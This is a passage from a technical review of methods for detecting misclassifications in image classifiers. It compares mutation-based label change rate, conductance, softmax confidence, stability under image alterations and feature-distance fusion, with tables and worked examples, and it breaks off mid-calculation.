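On the 100-class test set, computing LCR for 5,000 images takes half a million runs. Combining LCR with conductance avoided about 50 false alarms compared with conductance alone, but missed three more errors. Running the mutants only on images whose conductance score is close to the threshold would take fewer runs, and LCR is unlikely to change the decision on the others, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

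### How much the two signals overlap

Wu and colleagues treat the higher AUROC as confirmation that two such different methods complement each other. But the two detectors may flag mostly the same images, so using both may not provide twice as much information.

Wu and colleagues didn't report how the two scores are related, or how many errors each detector caught that the other missed. Their AUROCs do allow a rough estimate, though. Suppose that each score follows a bell curve for correct predictions and another of equal width for wrong ones. Suppose also that the scores are unrelated within each group, so that among the wrong predictions, say, a high LCR tells nothing about the conductance score. Each AUROC then corresponds to a value z, the point below which that share of a standard bell curve lies, and the best combination of two scores has

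z = √(z₁² + z₂²)

With 100 classes, conductance's AUROC of 0.941 gives z₁ = 1.56 and LCR's 0.901 gives z₂ = 1.29. The combined z is 2.02, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.979. The table compares this predicted value with the measured one.

| Classifier | Conductance alone | Both, as measured | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.971 |
| InceptionV3, 50 classes | 0.944 | 0.957 | 0.985 |
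| InceptionV3, 100 classes | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.979 |

Combining the scores achieved about a third of the possible gain with 50 classes and about a seventh on the other two datasets. So conductance already detects most of what LCR detects. The same simplified model reproduces all three measured results to within 0.001 if the two scores have a correlation of about 0.6, both among the correct predictions and among the wrong ones. Many correct predictions have LCRs at or near zero, so real LCRs don't follow a bell curve and the 0.6 is only a rough guide. It suggests that the two signals overlap heavily but aren't identical.

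The gain was largest with 50 classes, where the network was the most accurate of the three. Wu and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' observation that LCR works better on more accurate networks, and they reason that a stronger LCR contributes more to the combination. The estimate above is consistent with that last step. If the overlap is about the same on all three datasets, LCR should help most where it is nearly as good as conductance. With 50 classes, its AUROC was only 0.013 lower, compared with 0.040 on the other two datasets.

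The link to accuracy is less certain. Wang and colleagues based their observation on their digit and CIFAR-10 networks, which differ in much more than accuracy. Wu and colleagues add three networks, but only one clearly shows the effect.

### The missing confidence baseline

The experiment does not compare either detector with MSP, the obvious baseline for both. Kalita and Singh observe that researchers seldom compare stability scores with MSP, even though the scores are supposed to improve on it.

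On other CIFAR-10 classifiers, MSP's AUROC ranged from 0.91 (Chen and colleagues) to about 0.94 (Granese and colleagues). *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ConfidNet, reported 0.915. The combined detector's 0.933 lies inside that range, so MSP might have matched it on ResNet20. These studies don't prove that it would have, because they used different networks, which make different errors.

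Corbière and colleagues did compare their detector, ConfidNet, with MSP, and found a small improvement. ConfidNet reads the classifier's internal features, as the conductance detector does. It had a higher AUROC than MSP on all five classifiers they tested, but the gain was 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and never more than 0.007. The conductance detector's lead over MSP could well be that small, or MSP could be ahead.

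Comparing conductance plus MSP with conductance plus LCR would reveal more about whether LCR is useful than testing MSP alone, which wouldn't settle the question. Even where the margin can be calculated from the conductances, a small detector trained on a limited number of errors may estimate it badly. LCR tends to be high where the margin is small, so it may have helped only by supplying information about confidence that the conductance detector had failed to learn. If so, adding MSP would bring the same gain without 100 extra runs of the network.

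### Few errors and familiar images

Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and for the 50-class network they would be wide. The network's validation recalls are consistent with 47 errors among 2,500 images. At the chosen thresholds, conductance caught 41 of these errors (0.872) and the combined detector caught 42 (0.894). A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.90 to 0.99 for an AUROC of 0.944 measured on 47 errors. The difference between the two detectors is less uncertain because both were tested on the same images, but calculating its interval would require their scores for each image. The experiment's largest AUROC gain, 0.013, is therefore also its least certain. The test results, with 175 errors, are better evidence that the gain is real.

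The 47 errors are suspiciously few. The network classified 98.1% of the validation images correctly, compared with 93.0% of the test images. A likely reason is that InceptionV3 had already been trained on the validation images. Developers normally start from a version of the network trained on ImageNet's training images and then adapt it to fewer classes, and the validation images may have come from that same collection. The test images probably did not, because the test sets hold exactly 50 images per class, the same number as ImageNet's official validation set.

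The threshold results fit this explanation. A network tends to be more confident and more stable on images it has learned from, so a threshold set on those images will be too strict for new ones and will discard more correct predictions than expected. With 50 classes, the conductance threshold kept 87.3% of correct predictions on the validation images but only 82.0% on the test images. LCR's share fell from 84.4% to 81.6%, while its recall on wrong predictions rose from 87.2% to 94.3%. The 100-class network shows the same pattern. The pattern is absent on CIFAR-10, where conductance kept slightly more of the correct predictions on the test images than on the validation images.

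Another problem is that the combined detector's training data included the conductance detector's scores for the same images that the conductance detector had learned from. A trained detector usually separates right from wrong better on those images than on new ones, so the combined detector probably learned to give conductance too much weight. LCR has no such advantage because it isn't fitted to examples of errors. This flaw probably worked against the paper's conclusion, since a combined detector that gave LCR its proper weight might have gained more.

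Setting aside separate images for the combined detector would remove the problem but would leave fewer errors to learn from. Corbière and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead of on the classifier's own training images. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is higher when more of the flagged predictions are wrong. For a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, this area fell from 43.9% to 34.2%, because the network is so accurate that it makes very few errors on a small held-out set. It fell by only one point on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on CIFAR-100, where the network got about a third of the held-out images wrong.

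Wu and colleagues could have avoided most of this loss by splitting the training images into five parts, training the conductance detector on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating this until every image had a score from a detector that wasn't trained on it.

### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment. The closest follow-up is *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021), which Briot co-wrote but which doesn't cite the 2019 paper. It compares an internal detector, a weight-altering method and MSP on the same network, which assigns a class to every pixel in images of street scenes.

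Their internal detector, ObsNet, is a second network about as large as the first. It receives the image along with feature maps from several layers of the first network, and learns to predict which pixels the first network gets wrong. To give ObsNet enough errors to learn from, Besnier and colleagues create more by attacking randomly shaped patches of the training images. Like mutation testing, the weight-altering method adds random noise to the weights to make a group of slightly different networks.

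For detecting ordinary errors on CamVid, a set of road scenes, ObsNet had an AUROC of 0.903, the altered networks 0.856 and MSP 0.844. As in the 2019 experiment, the internal detector beat the weight-altering one, and here both beat MSP. But ObsNet has advantages that the conductance detector lacked, including its larger size, access to the image and training on artificial errors, so its lead isn't due only to the feature maps.

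ObsNet does depend on the feature maps, though. On a version of the dataset with animals pasted into the scenes, it scored 0.891 when trained without the artificial errors. Its score fell to 0.744 without access to the feature maps, but only to 0.882 without the image.

An internal detector's lead can also vary a lot between studies. Besnier and colleagues also tested ConfidNet on CamVid, where it scored 0.886 and MSP scored 0.844, a lead of 0.042. Corbière and colleagues had used the same dataset and a similar network, and MSP got the same score, but ConfidNet reached only 0.850. Neither study combined an internal detector with a weight-altering one, so the 2019 result on combining them is still based on three classifiers.

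## Whether stability tells more than confidence

Wu and colleagues never compared LCR with MSP, so their experiment can't show whether stability adds anything to confidence. The belief that it does is older than LCR. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced the feature-squeezing detector for attacked images. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) applied similar reasoning to ordinary errors, arguing that a prediction is more likely to be correct if the output barely changes when the image is blurred, mirrored or changed in contrast.

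Kalita and Singh tested this belief directly in October 2026 by altering the images instead of the weights. Stability added almost nothing beyond confidence on ordinary images, but it helped when noise or an attack had made the network's confidence misleading.

### When a second signal can help

Suppose that 1,000 images all have an MSP of 0.90, and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong. If a second signal flags 20% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the correct ones, then 20 of the 200 flagged images are errors. This is the same 10% error rate as in the full set, so the flag is useless. If the signal instead flags half of the wrong predictions and still 20% of the correct ones, the flag distinguishes between images with the same MSP, because 50 of the 230 flagged images are errors (22%), compared with 50 of the other 770 (6%).

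A second signal is useful only if it still tends to differ between correct and wrong predictions among images with the same value of the first signal.

A signal can fail the condition and still look like a reasonable detector on its own. Suppose 1,000 images have an MSP of 0.99, of which 10 are misclassified, and another 1,000 have an MSP of 0.70, of which 300 are misclassified. A signal flags 5% of the first group and 60% of the second, whether or not the predictions are correct. Overall, it flags 58% of the errors and 28% of the correct predictions, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. The signal separates errors from correct predictions only because it tracks MSP, so adding it to MSP does not improve error detection.

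Shin and Kim found an example of this with distance-based detectors. When distance was the only signal, comparing an image's features with those of training images from the predicted class, instead of all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

Kalita and Singh prove a version of the condition for stability scores, which depend only on the logits for the original image and on how those logits change when the detector alters the image. Suppose that, among images with identical original logits, the changes are unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. Then the stability score adds no information about correctness beyond what the logits already provide. The best possible detector ranks images by the probability that their predictions are correct. Adding the stability score doesn't change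 those probabilities, so the highest achievable AUROC stays the same.

The proof is about the best possible use of the logits, and MSP may not be the best use. A stability score could therefore improve on MSP by making up for its flaws, even if a better formula applied to the same logits would do just as well.

### What a changed label implies about the margin

For a label to change, a rival class has to catch up with the top class. Let m be the margin, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits, one for each class. The rival starts at least m behind, so it can catch up only if

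m ≤ Δ(rival) − Δ(top) ≤ |Δ(rival)| + |Δ(top)|

Call the last two terms a and b. Since (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)², the sum a + b is at most √2 × √(a² + b²). The size of the whole change, ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all classes, so it is at least √(a² + b²). A label can therefore change only if

m ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

Suppose an image has logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.1 for fox, so the margin is 1.5. An alteration changes the logits by (−0.6, +0.5, 0). The size of this change is √(0.36 + 0.25) = 0.78, and √2 times that is 1.10. This is less than the margin, so the label cannot change. The new logits are 3.4, 3.0 and 0.1, and the label is still cat. A change of (−0.9, +0.8, 0) has a size of 1.20, and √2 times that is 1.70. This exceeds the margin, so the label can change. In this case it changes to dog, because the new logits are 3.1 for cat and 3.3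 for dog.

A large enough change doesn't always flip the label. A change of (+0.9, +0.8, 0) also has a size of 1.20, but it gives 4.9 for cat and 3.3 for dog, which widens the margin.

The change in the logits is what matters, and the visible change to the picture is a poor guide to its size. On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that JPEG compression altered the pixels about half as much as a 10% increase in brightness did, but it flipped 21.7% of the labels in one group of networks, compared with 2.8% for the brightness increase.

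The inequality shows why stability is likely to repeat the information already in confidence. Whether a label flips depends on the margin and on the change in the logits. The original output already gives the margin, so stability can add information only through the change in the logits.

### Predicting stability without testing it

The inequality also lets a system predict from the margin alone that a label won't flip. Kalita and Singh measure √2 × ‖Δ‖ on a set of calibration images, taking the largest value for each image over all the alterations. They then choose a threshold that about 95% of these values don't exceed. With 99 calibration images, for instance, the threshold is the 95th smallest. A new image whose margin is above the threshold gets a certificate.

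If the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, at most 5% of them will get a certificate and then have their prediction change under one of the alterations. The calibration images need no labels, because the method uses only logits. Certifying a new image requires no model runs beyond the one that produced its prediction.

The guarantee held by a wide margin in all 84 runs in which Kalita and Singh tested it. On average, only 0.02% of images were certified and still flipped. The method is very cautious, though, and certified just 23% of images at this setting. The share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for vision transformers on STL-10.

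Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. The certificate can therefore serve as a filter that takes little compute, but any high threshold on the margin would have a similar effect. The certificate guarantees only that a prediction won't flip, so a certified prediction can still be wrong.

### The test on ordinary images

Kalita and Singh used six mild alterations: a rotation by 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. To check that the subject stayed recognisable, they had a vision-language model classify 360 altered images and 60 originals without seeing the labels. It gave the original class every time.

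From the six altered copies, they calculated three scores. Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label, so it is the image-altering counterpart of 1 − LCR. Confidence deviation is the average amount by which the top probability moves, up or down. The consistency score combines them:

consistency = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − confidence deviation)

If one copy in six changes label and the top probability moves by 0.10 on average, the consistency score is ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.87.

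They ran 201 evaluations, three for each combination of classifier and dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10, a collection of landscapes and street scenes, and a set of retinal scans. Some classifiers were frozen networks, in which the earlier layers were already trained on ImageNet and only a new last layer was trained on the task. Others were published networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Each ensemble had five separately trained last layers that used the same features. The table gives the average AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

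| Classifiers | Runs | MSP | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of thirteen | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

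The consistency score did worse than MSP in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the gap was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and MSP did better for every combination of network and dataset. The gap was smallest for the networks trained from scratch, but the consistency score still beat MSP in only 3 of 42 runs.

Label stability does so badly partly because it can take only seven values with six copies, and most images have the highest one, which leaves many pairs of images tied. Suppose a score had only two values, depending on whether any label changed, and a label changed for 55% of the errors and 15% of the correct predictions. Its AUROC would be only 0.70, even though errors were more than three times as likely to be flagged. Confidence deviation varies continuously, which helps explain why the consistency score does better than label stability.

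A weaker detector could still improve a stronger one, so Kalita and Singh also combined the signals. They fitted a logistic regression to MSP and the margin, then added label stability, which raised AUROC by 0.001. Adding confidence deviation as well left AUROC 0.001 below its original value. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, where a second signal would be most useful, label stability alone scored 0.508, which is close to chance.

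Next they tested the condition by sorting each frozen network's images into ten groups by margin and checking whether, within a group, wrong predictions had larger logit changes than correct ones. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and was above 0.5 in only 37 of 84 runs. So an alteration moves the logits of correct and wrong predictions by about the same amount, and the images that flip are mostly those with small margins.

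This test differs slightly from the one the proof requires, because it holds the margin fixed instead of all the logits and measures the size of the change but not its direction. Two images could move equally far, one towards the runner-up and the other away from it. Label stability does depend on direction, but it reached only 0.535 within the margin groups. Adding both measures to a regression on the margin raised AUROC by 0.003 on average, so there is little sign of useful information in the direction either.

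The consistency score performed worse as the alterations got stronger. For the networks trained from scratch, its result fell from 0.903 at the mildest of five strengths to 0.755 at the strongest, while MSP, which uses only the original image, stayed at 0.920. Kalita and Singh also tried three other definitions of confidence deviation and different weights for the score's two parts, but none of these changes brought it within 0.04 of MSP on the frozen convolutional networks.

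On a laptop graphics processor, all this took between 8 and 15 times as long as a single prediction.

### Why averaging worked and counting didn't

Averaging the probabilities over altered copies of an image beat MSP on ordinary errors for the networks trained from scratch, by 0.939 to 0.920. Before running their later tests, Kalita and Singh had predicted in writing that no score based on altered images would beat MSP on clean data.

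Their explanation is that averaging gives a better estimate of the same probability that the original output estimates. A single top probability depends partly on chance, since shifting the image by two pixels might have changed it slightly. Averaging several top probabilities cancels some of that variation.

Suppose two images both have an MSP of 0.90. For three altered copies of the first image, the classifier gives the originally predicted class probabilities of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.93. For three altered copies of the second, it gives 0.62, 0.66 and 0.58. The predicted label never changes, so label stability is perfect for both images. The average probability over all four versions is 0.905 for the first image and 0.69 for the second, which correctly marks the second as more doubtful.

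Confidence deviation would also distinguish these two images, but it does not show the direction of a change. A fall in the top probability from 0.90 to 0.62 counts the same as a rise from 0.62 to 0.90, whereas an average goes down with the fall and up with the rise.

Comparing 0.939 with the consistency score's 0.904 isn't entirely fair, because the averaging used different alterations. The mixed set of thirteen networks allows a better comparison, because Kalita and Singh tested both averaging and counting there with test-time augmentation, which means running a network on altered copies of an image. Counting label agreement scored only 0.742, while average confidence tied with MSP at 0.865, so in that set averaging beat counting but didn't improve on MSP.

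*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the same ordering in a different task, answering questions about images. Averaging a small model's probabilities across several altered inputs gave better answers than taking a majority vote. The paper attributes this to the vote discarding information about confidence.

Averaging can also lower accuracy. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) tested it on three medical image datasets with four networks each, and accuracy improved in only one of the twelve combinations. In the worst case reported, a small network's accuracy on slides of bowel tissue fell from 88.1% to 59.6% with 50 altered copies, although the alterations were ordinary flips, mild rotations and modest colour changes. These figures measure how often the averaged prediction is right, not how well the average ranks errors, but they are still a reason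 to check any set of alterations on labelled images from the task before relying on it.

### Noise

Stability should be more useful where the original output is misleading. Kalita and Singh tested this with CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Over the whole collection, the consistency score was still slightly behind MSP, at 0.828 against 0.835. The consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, but was worse by about 0.04 on blurred images.

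Noise made the networks badly overconfident, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, stability generally added more where the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

Blurring, which removes some of the noise, was the most useful single alteration for noisy images. If blurring changes the label, the noise probably produced the original one. A score based on blurring alone reached 0.878 under noise, while the margin reached 0.753. The condition for added information holds here, since blurring affects two noisy images differently even when they have the same logits, if the network recognised the subject in one and responded to the noise in the other.

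Kalita and Singh then fitted a detector that combined the stability scores with confidence, and compared it with one that used confidence alone. The table gives the gain in AUROC on noisy images for each set of images they used for fitting.

| Images used to fit the combined detector | Gain on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| All the other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
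| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Other families of corruption (blur, weather, digital) | 0.002 |

The combined detector was much better only if it had learned from labelled noisy images. When it was fitted on other corruption families and then tested on blur, adding stability lowered AUROC by 0.046.

That result is compatible with the consistency score's lead over the margin under noise, which required no fitting, because the relative value of the two signals depends on the images. A detector fitted on clean images learns to rely on confidence, because confidence works better on them, and it still relies on confidence when images are noisy. A system might first check whether an image is noisy and switch to stability only if it is, but Kalita and Singh didn't test such a system.

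### Attacks

An attack can make confidence far more misleading than noise does. Kalita and Singh ran the PGD attack on the networks trained from scratch. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones. The columns show the largest change the attack could make to any pixel, on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Score | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
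| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of the penultimate features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

MSP gets worse as the attack gets stronger. With changes of up to 8, it ranked nearly every attacked image as more trustworthy than a clean one. The consistency score beat MSP in all 42 runs at every strength.

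The results were similar when the task was to separate wrong from correct predictions instead of attacked from clean images. On a mixture of clean images and images under the weakest attack, the consistency score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for MSP.

The choice of alteration also matters for detecting attacks. A consistency score based only on adding faint noise reached 0.583 against the weakest attack and 0.061 against the strongest. This noise does little to undo the attacker's changes, while blurring and compression can remove part of them.

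The best detector in the table combines a stability test with a measurement of the classifier's internal features. It alters the image in the same six ways, but measures how much the penultimate-layer features change instead of tracking the label or the top probability. An attacked image may keep its wrong label under every alteration even though the features behind that label change considerably. Measuring the features raised AUROC from 0.829 to 0.914 at the weakest attack. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a similar detector that records both whether the label flips and how much the early- and middle-layer features vary across altered copies.

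The advantage holds only for attacks. On ordinary errors, the movement of the features didn't beat MSP. It was also much worse at recognising photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.768 against 0.890. The consistency score was also lower than MSP on that task, at 0.841. The version that used only faint noise reached 0.910, which Kalita and Singh hadn't predicted.

An attacker who knows how the consistency score works can evade it, but only by giving up most of the attack's success in changing labels.

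### Predictions that are stable and wrong

Stability tests miss errors that persist when the image is altered, just as confidence misses errors made with high confidence. For example, a frozen ResNet-18 classified 62.9% of the retinal test scans correctly, yet its label stayed the same after 91.3% of the alterations.

Part of the cause was that class frequencies differed between the training and test images. Scans with drusen, which are deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. The network had learned to predict drusen rarely, and it recognised only 12% of these scans. Its wrong predictions for them were as stable as its other predictions.

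To check this explanation, Kalita and Singh created the same mismatch on CIFAR-10. They removed 98% of the training images of birds and cats, then tested on equal numbers of every class. The share of birds and cats that the network recognised fell from 77% to 9%, while their average label stability fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

Someone who knows how common each class is in use can apply a simple correction, which adds to each logit the logarithm of the class's share in use divided by its share in training. For drusen, this is ln(0.25/0.08) = 1.14. For healthy scans, which made up 47.2% of the training images, it is ln(0.25/0.472) = −0.64. A scan whose drusen logit was up to 1.78 below its healthy logit would now be labelled "drusen". Averaged over all the networks tested on these scans, the correction raised the share of drusen recognised from 14% to 53%.

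It closed about 40% of the gap between average consistency and accuracy. Fully retraining the networks on retinal scans also narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so unequal class sizes don't fully explain the gap.

### What this implies for LCR

Kalita and Singh altered images, whereas LCR alters weights, so their measurements don't show whether LCR adds anything to MSP. The inequality still applies to LCR, because its derivation uses only the logits before and after a change, whatever caused the change. A mutant can therefore flip a label only if the margin is at most √2 times the size of the mutation's change to the logits. For LCR to add information, mutations must affect correct and wrong predictions differently even when the original logits are the same.

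There is some reason to doubt that stability tells more than confidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, altering images worked about as well as altering weights on ordinary errors. They also explain LCR by saying that misclassified images lie close to the decision boundary, and the margin already measures that closeness. But this evidence is indirect, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and catch different errors.

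A mutation could, in principle, reveal something the logits don't. Suppose two images both have a logit of 4.0 for cat and 2.5 for dog. In one, the cat logit comes from two internal units that contribute 2.0 each. In the other, it comes from forty units that contribute 0.1 each. A mutant that silences one contributing unit lowers the cat logit to 2.0 for the first image, which flips the label, but only to 3.9 for the second. The two images have the same margin and could have the same MSP, but their LCRs would differ.

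Such differences may not help to find errors. In the example of the orange and the matchstick, the correct prediction depended on a few strong feature maps and the wrong one on many weak contributions. Mutating those maps would therefore tend to give the correct prediction the higher LCR, whereas the detector needs the wrong prediction to have the higher LCR. Real mutations also affect earlier layers, so the example only shows that LCR doesn't necessarily give the same information as the margin.

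The comparison of averaging and counting also applies to mutants. LCR uses each mutant's label but not its probabilities. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) describes both options for dropout. The variation ratio, which is close to LCR, is the share of runs that disagree with the overall prediction, while the mean softmax averages the probabilities. Anyone who has already run 100 mutants, as Wu and colleagues did, could calculate the average with almost no extra computation.

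Averaging over altered networks doesn't always help. The ensembles of five last layers, whose members differ only in their final weights, raised MSP's AUROC only from 0.851 to 0.854. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) averaged over randomly altered networks to recognise unfamiliar images. Without a correction, this was slightly worse than MSP, with an AUROC of 0.725 against 0.735 for images that resembled the training classes and 0.844 against 0.860 for very different ones. Correcting the same networks raised the scores to 0.765 and 0.879. Randomly altering the weights seems to introduce errors, which may outweigh what the extra networks contribute.

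LCR probably also misses stable errors. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), a study of aircraft recognition, explains why disagreement between versions of a network can be near zero for a class with very few training examples: all the versions favor other classes over the rare one, so they agree on the wrong answer. Mutants share nearly all their weights with the original network, so they are likely to share its bias against rare classes.

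Anyone with a set of mutants could easily run the missing test. They would group the images by margin, as Kalita and Singh did, and check whether wrong predictions have a higher LCR than correct ones within each group.

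## Whether the network's internal features tell more than confidence

A classifier computes its logits from its penultimate features, so the features contain all the information in its confidence and possibly more. Two studies looked for extra information by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of correctly classified images, then combining this distance with MSP. Gogulapati found that adding the distance lowered AUROC by 0.042, but Shin and Kim reported that their detector, CANARY, did at least as well as MSP in 382 of 385 test conditions.

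The results are compatible because Gogulapati's fusion rule handled the extra signal badly, and CANARY's gains are consistent but small, averaging less than 0.01 on each of its five main networks.

### A distance that made the detector worse

Gogulapati trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed MSP, entropy and a distance for each prediction. The distance is between the image's 512 penultimate-layer features and the average features of correctly classified images of the predicted class in a separate set of 1,000 images. Each feature is measured in units of its standard deviation.

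A logistic regression then combined the scores into an estimated probability of error. Gogulapati fitted it on another 1,000 images, 76 of which the network got wrong. The table gives the results on 10,000 test images, of which the network got 708 wrong. Its last three columns show the number of errors among the predictions a system accepts when it takes the most trusted 50%, 80% or 90%.

| Score | AUROC | Errors at 50% | Errors at 80% | Errors at 90% |
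|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.8224 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.9235 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| All three | 0.8814 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Adding entropy to MSP changed almost nothing, because the two rank the test images in nearly the same order. Adding distance quadrupled the errors among the most trusted half of the predictions but barely changed them among the most trusted 90%.

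A lack of information in the distance can't explain this drop. If the distance were useless, a good rule would give it a weight of zero and keep the AUROC of 0.9235. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, make the point with a classical theorem from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The best possible detector takes the values of all its signals and ranks predictions by how common those values are among correct predictions, divided by how common they are among wrong ones. A useless signal leaves that ratio unchanged, and an informative one improves the ranking. An extra signal can therefore hurt only if the fitted rule uses it badly. (The drop doesn't show that the distance is informative either.)

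Gogulapati published the fitted weights, which make it possible to see what went wrong. In the original units of the three scores, the rule is

log-odds of an error = −16.204 + 10.339 × MSP + 9.797 × entropy + 4.245 × distance

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. The positive weight on MSP looks like a mistake, but entropy falls as MSP rises, and the two terms together still make a less confident prediction more suspect.

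In this hypothetical example, two images have ordinary distances, and in each case a single rival class gets all the remaining probability. The last two columns give the probability of an error estimated by the fitted rule without distance and by the rule with it.

| Image | MSP | Distance | Without distance | With distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9999 | 0.70 | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 0.99 | 0.55 | 5.8% | 4.4% |

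Adding distance makes the rule rank A as more suspect than B, reversing the order given by MSP and by the rule without distance. Lowering the confidence from 0.9999 to 0.99 adds only 0.44 to the log-odds, whereas one standard deviation of distance adds 0.59. In the most confident half of the network's predictions, only 8 in 5,000 are wrong, and the confidences are so close together that distance mostly decides the order.

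The form of the rule contributes to the problem. A weighted sum of raw MSP and entropy can't give the safest predictions a low enough chance of error. Even with an MSP of 1 and an entropy of 0, the rule without distance gives a 3.5% chance of error, about twenty times the actual rate in the most trusted half. The predictions are still ranked correctly when confidence is the only signal, but adding another signal can easily change the ranking for the worse.

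The fitting data couldn't correct this because, at the error rate in the test set, the most confident 500 of the 1,000 fitting images would contain only about one error. Logistic regression is also fitted to give accurate probabilities, not to rank images well. Adding the distance barely changed the accuracy of the probabilities, whose mean squared error was 0.0533 without it and 0.0535 with it.

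Gogulapati suggests a similar explanation and two others. The distance may largely repeat what confidence already shows, or it may be too crude because it ignores correlations between features. None of the three has been tested directly. The rank correlation between distance and confidence was only about 0.39, so the distance doesn't simply duplicate confidence, but what it adds may be noise. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the loss. Gogulapati trained the network only once, so this interval doesn't include variation between training runs.

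### Certified error limits

A user can't choose a threshold from AUROC alone. Gogulapati also tested how many predictions a user could accept with each score while guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5%.

The guarantee comes from a separate set of labelled calibration images. Suppose a threshold accepts 178 of them and all 178 predictions are correct. The true error rate needn't be zero, because a rule with a small error rate could have been lucky. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors in m accepted images would be (1 − p)ᵐ. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to a chosen small number δ, which gives

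limit = 1 − δ^(1/m)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and for one threshold fixed in advance, 59 accepted images without an error are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5%. Gogulapati compared 315 rules, formed from five scores, 21 thresholds for each score and three sizes of calibration set. With so many rules, some would look safe by luck, so Gogulapati divided the 0.05 by 315 to keep all the limits valid at once with 95% confidence. This raises the requirement to 171 accepted images without an error, and 178 give a limit of 4.80%.

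The table shows the share of test images that each score accepted at the 5% target.

| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
| Entropy | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| Distance | none | none | 61.96% |
| All three | none | 67.67% | 80.61% |

With 250 calibration images, one confident mistake is enough to leave a score with no qualifying threshold. A threshold must accept at least 171 images if none of them is misclassified, and at least 220 if one is. When the classifier gets about 8% of the calibration images wrong, a score can hardly accept 220 of the 250 with only one error among them. Entropy qualified by accepting 178 images without an error, but no threshold on the three-signal fusion qualified. A worse ranking therefore matters most when there are few labelled images.

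With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target error rate, the three-signal fusion accepted 421 fewer test images than entropy but made four more errors, 178 against 174. Their actual error rates were 2.21% and 2.05%, well below the target, because the limits are conservative when they must cover 315 rules at once. At a 10% target, the scores using confidence hardly differed, but that target is easy to meet because the classifier's overall error rate was only 7.1%.

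The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the calibration images. It doesn't cover noise, new camera equipment or any other distribution shift.

### How CANARY fuses distance with confidence

Shin and Kim use a different distance and a more restricted fusion rule. CANARY works in four steps.

1. It removes the main directions of variation from the features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features, CANARY drops the top 512 directions and keeps what remains, the residual.
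2. It measures how unusual the residual is for the predicted class. If the label is "cat", CANARY finds the distance to the 100th nearest residual among correctly classified training images of cats.
3. It converts both signals to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images. The distance percentile is the share of those images with a larger distance, and the MSP percentile is the share with a lower MSP. A low percentile is suspicious in both cases.
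4. It joins the two percentiles with one weight, w.

The fused score is

S = w × ln(MSP percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(distance percentile)

and a lower S means a more suspect prediction. Suppose image A has an MSP percentile of 0.40 and a distance percentile of 0.02, while image B has 0.30 and 0.60. MSP alone ranks B as more suspect. With w at 0.70, the value for the convolutional network EfficientNet-B4,

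S(A) = 0.70 × (−0.916) + 0.30 × (−3.912) = −1.82

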